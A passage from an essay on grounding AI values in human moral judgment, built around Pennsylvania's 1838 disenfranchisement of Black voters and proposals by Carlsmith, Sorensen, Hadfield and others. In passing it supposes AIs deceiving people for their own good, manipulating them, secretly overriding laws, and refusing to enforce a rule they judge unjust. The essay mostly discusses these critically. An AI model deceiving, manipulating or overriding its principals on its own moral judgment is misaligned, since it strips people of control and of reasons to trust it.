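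Kierans and colleagues object that coherent extrapolated volition is "volitional all the way down". An AI following it would deceive us if it concluded that idealized people would approve of a well-meant deception. They propose requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wish could override, because almost any set of goals depends on these things. Those requirements would have ruled out Sterigere's false claims but not the exclusion itself, which officials could have enforced honestly, competently and predictably.

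Even developers who don't plan to fulfill humanity's deepest wishes may be unable to avoid some extrapolation. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that AIs will often have to extend human concepts to decisions that people have never had to make. Philosophers do something similar when they test a principle against a strange case. Carlsmith calls the skill he wants "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to do it. For example, people who start from the same values could extend them differently to the question of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. We may want an AI to extend our values as we would on reflection, just because they are ours.

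Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A highly capable AI could predict people's reactions far better than an advertiser can, so it would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them were fair. Often it couldn't ask them, because they might not understand the situation, there might be no time, or their answer might depend on how the AI phrased the question. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be able to reason about such cases as we would. He is more worried about whether they will be disposed to, since developers have no experiment that shows whether an ethical answer is right.

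Carlsmith doesn't think developers must solve all of philosophy first. Killing people or lying about one's motives is easy to classify as bad behavior, and an AI can leave many harder questions to people. One reader replied that human philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. The reader argued that developers would then have to impose one tradition on everyone or have AIs reproduce every tradition, and found neither acceptable. Carlsmith treats "whose philosophy?" as the same kind of question as "aligned to whom?" and doesn't try to settle either.

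### Who has the right to decide

We might instead hold that people have a right to decide their own norms, even if they sometimes decide badly. An AI should then respect people's views or decisions because they are theirs. This premise has two main forms, one about opinions and one about institutions.

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed the first form in 2024 as one kind of *pluralistic alignment*. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Raw text doesn't supply the right proportions, since some groups write far more than others, so developers would also need surveys. This goal is appealing because minority opinions keep their share. In 1838, a matching model would have expressed the dissenters' view 37 percent of the time.

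Matching proportions works better for representing opinions than for making decisions. Suppose an AI clerk had to decide whether each Black applicant could register to vote. To match the delegates, it would turn away 63 percent of them at random, a policy that no delegate supported. The clerk needs a rule for deciding who can register, and a distribution of opinions doesn't provide one.

In *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk for the machine learning conference ICML, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that human societies achieve alignment by classifying behavior as acceptable or unacceptable, through formal and informal processes, and that people adjust their conduct to the result. This doesn't require giving everyone the same preferences or averaging them. Hadfield therefore wants AI agents to be "normatively competent", meaning able to recognize and follow these classifications.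 A corpus contains many laws and rulings, and could include Pennsylvania's constitutions of both 1790 and 1838, but an agent also has to know which laws and rulings are in force and who had the authority to make them.

The exclusion of Black men from voting was a settled norm, judged by formal procedure alone. Elected institutions had debated it, courts had ruled that Black men had no right to vote, and the electorate had approved the new constitution. Purvis's committee disputed the majority's authority, arguing that taking away Black men's votes also removed their "check upon oppression" and left them at the mercy of a "despotic majority". Black men in Pennsylvania regained the vote only with the Fifteenth Amendment in 1870 (Reader, 2015, *Appeal of Forty Thousand Citizens*).

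This suggests a stricter premise, that an institution's decision has authority over people only if they can take part in making it and challenge it later. The Pennsylvania exclusion fails that test because it permanently removed a group from the process. But someone has to argue for the test, perhaps by appealing to considered judgments about fairness, because it doesn't come from the institutions themselves.

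A defender of institutions can also distinguish having the authority to decide from deciding correctly. The AI clerk could tell anyone who asked that the exclusion was unjust, and perhaps refuse to enforce it, without secretly changing the voting rolls. If AIs secretly overrode laws whenever they disagreed with them on moral grounds, people would have little protection when the AIs were wrong. On this view, the legitimacy premise limits what an AI may do about injustice, while the other premises help it recognize injustice.

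### Who does the correcting

The premises also differ over who should correct the opinions in the corpus and how much of the work a model may do.

| Bridge premise | Why the 1838 majority could be wrong | Who corrects it | What a model may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments as evidence | Its reasons were biased, circular or inconsistent with its own principles. | People who reflect on the judgments | Find errors and propose revisions |
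| Meaning | Careful debate might not have upheld its use of moral words. | The participants in moral debate | Describe usage and contribute arguments |
| Reflection | Better-informed people might have wanted something else. | Whoever works out what people would endorse | Possibly much of the work, if it reasons as people would |
| Legitimacy, through matching opinions | It couldn't be, since matching only reports its share. | Nobody | Represent each view in proportion |
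| Legitimacy, through institutions | It removed the excluded men's power to challenge the decision. | The people affected, through fair procedures | Give advice, but not replace their decision |

A sound argument is no less sound because a model produced it, so there is no obvious reason to keep models out of reflection or debate. Neuman suggests that models could find inconsistencies and counterexamples, and proposes a test. Researchers describe a society in which invented groups, such as the "Orins" and "Belans", have certain incomes, opportunities and risks. They then replace the invented names with familiar ones. If a model changes its verdict when nothing else has changed, it is responding to the names. The Pennsylvania delegates might have found it harder to defend their position if they had faced a similar question about taxpaying Orins.

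Brophy is more restrictive. Reflective equilibrium is a method for people who can endorse principles, and Brophy doubts that current models endorse anything. Developers therefore have to do the reflecting, even when a model criticizes its own answers during training. If only developers take part, the model may end up with a narrow set of values, so Brophy recommends including people from many backgrounds.

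Legitimacy depends on who makes the correction as well as whether it is sound. Neuman argues that a government can't fulfill a duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, even if the model predicts the answer correctly. The people concerned must be able to correct how the model represents them. Hadfield proposes a similar division of work, in which developers would train models to justify their behavior in debate and human juries would oversee what the models do.

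Unlike an ordinary debating partner, a model that helps us might be able to choose the wording that will persuade us. If so, our agreement with its correction would be weak evidence that we would have agreed after careful reflection. Purvis's readers could check his argument against the constitution and their own principles. People would need a similar way to check an AI's moral arguments without relying on the same AI to judge them.
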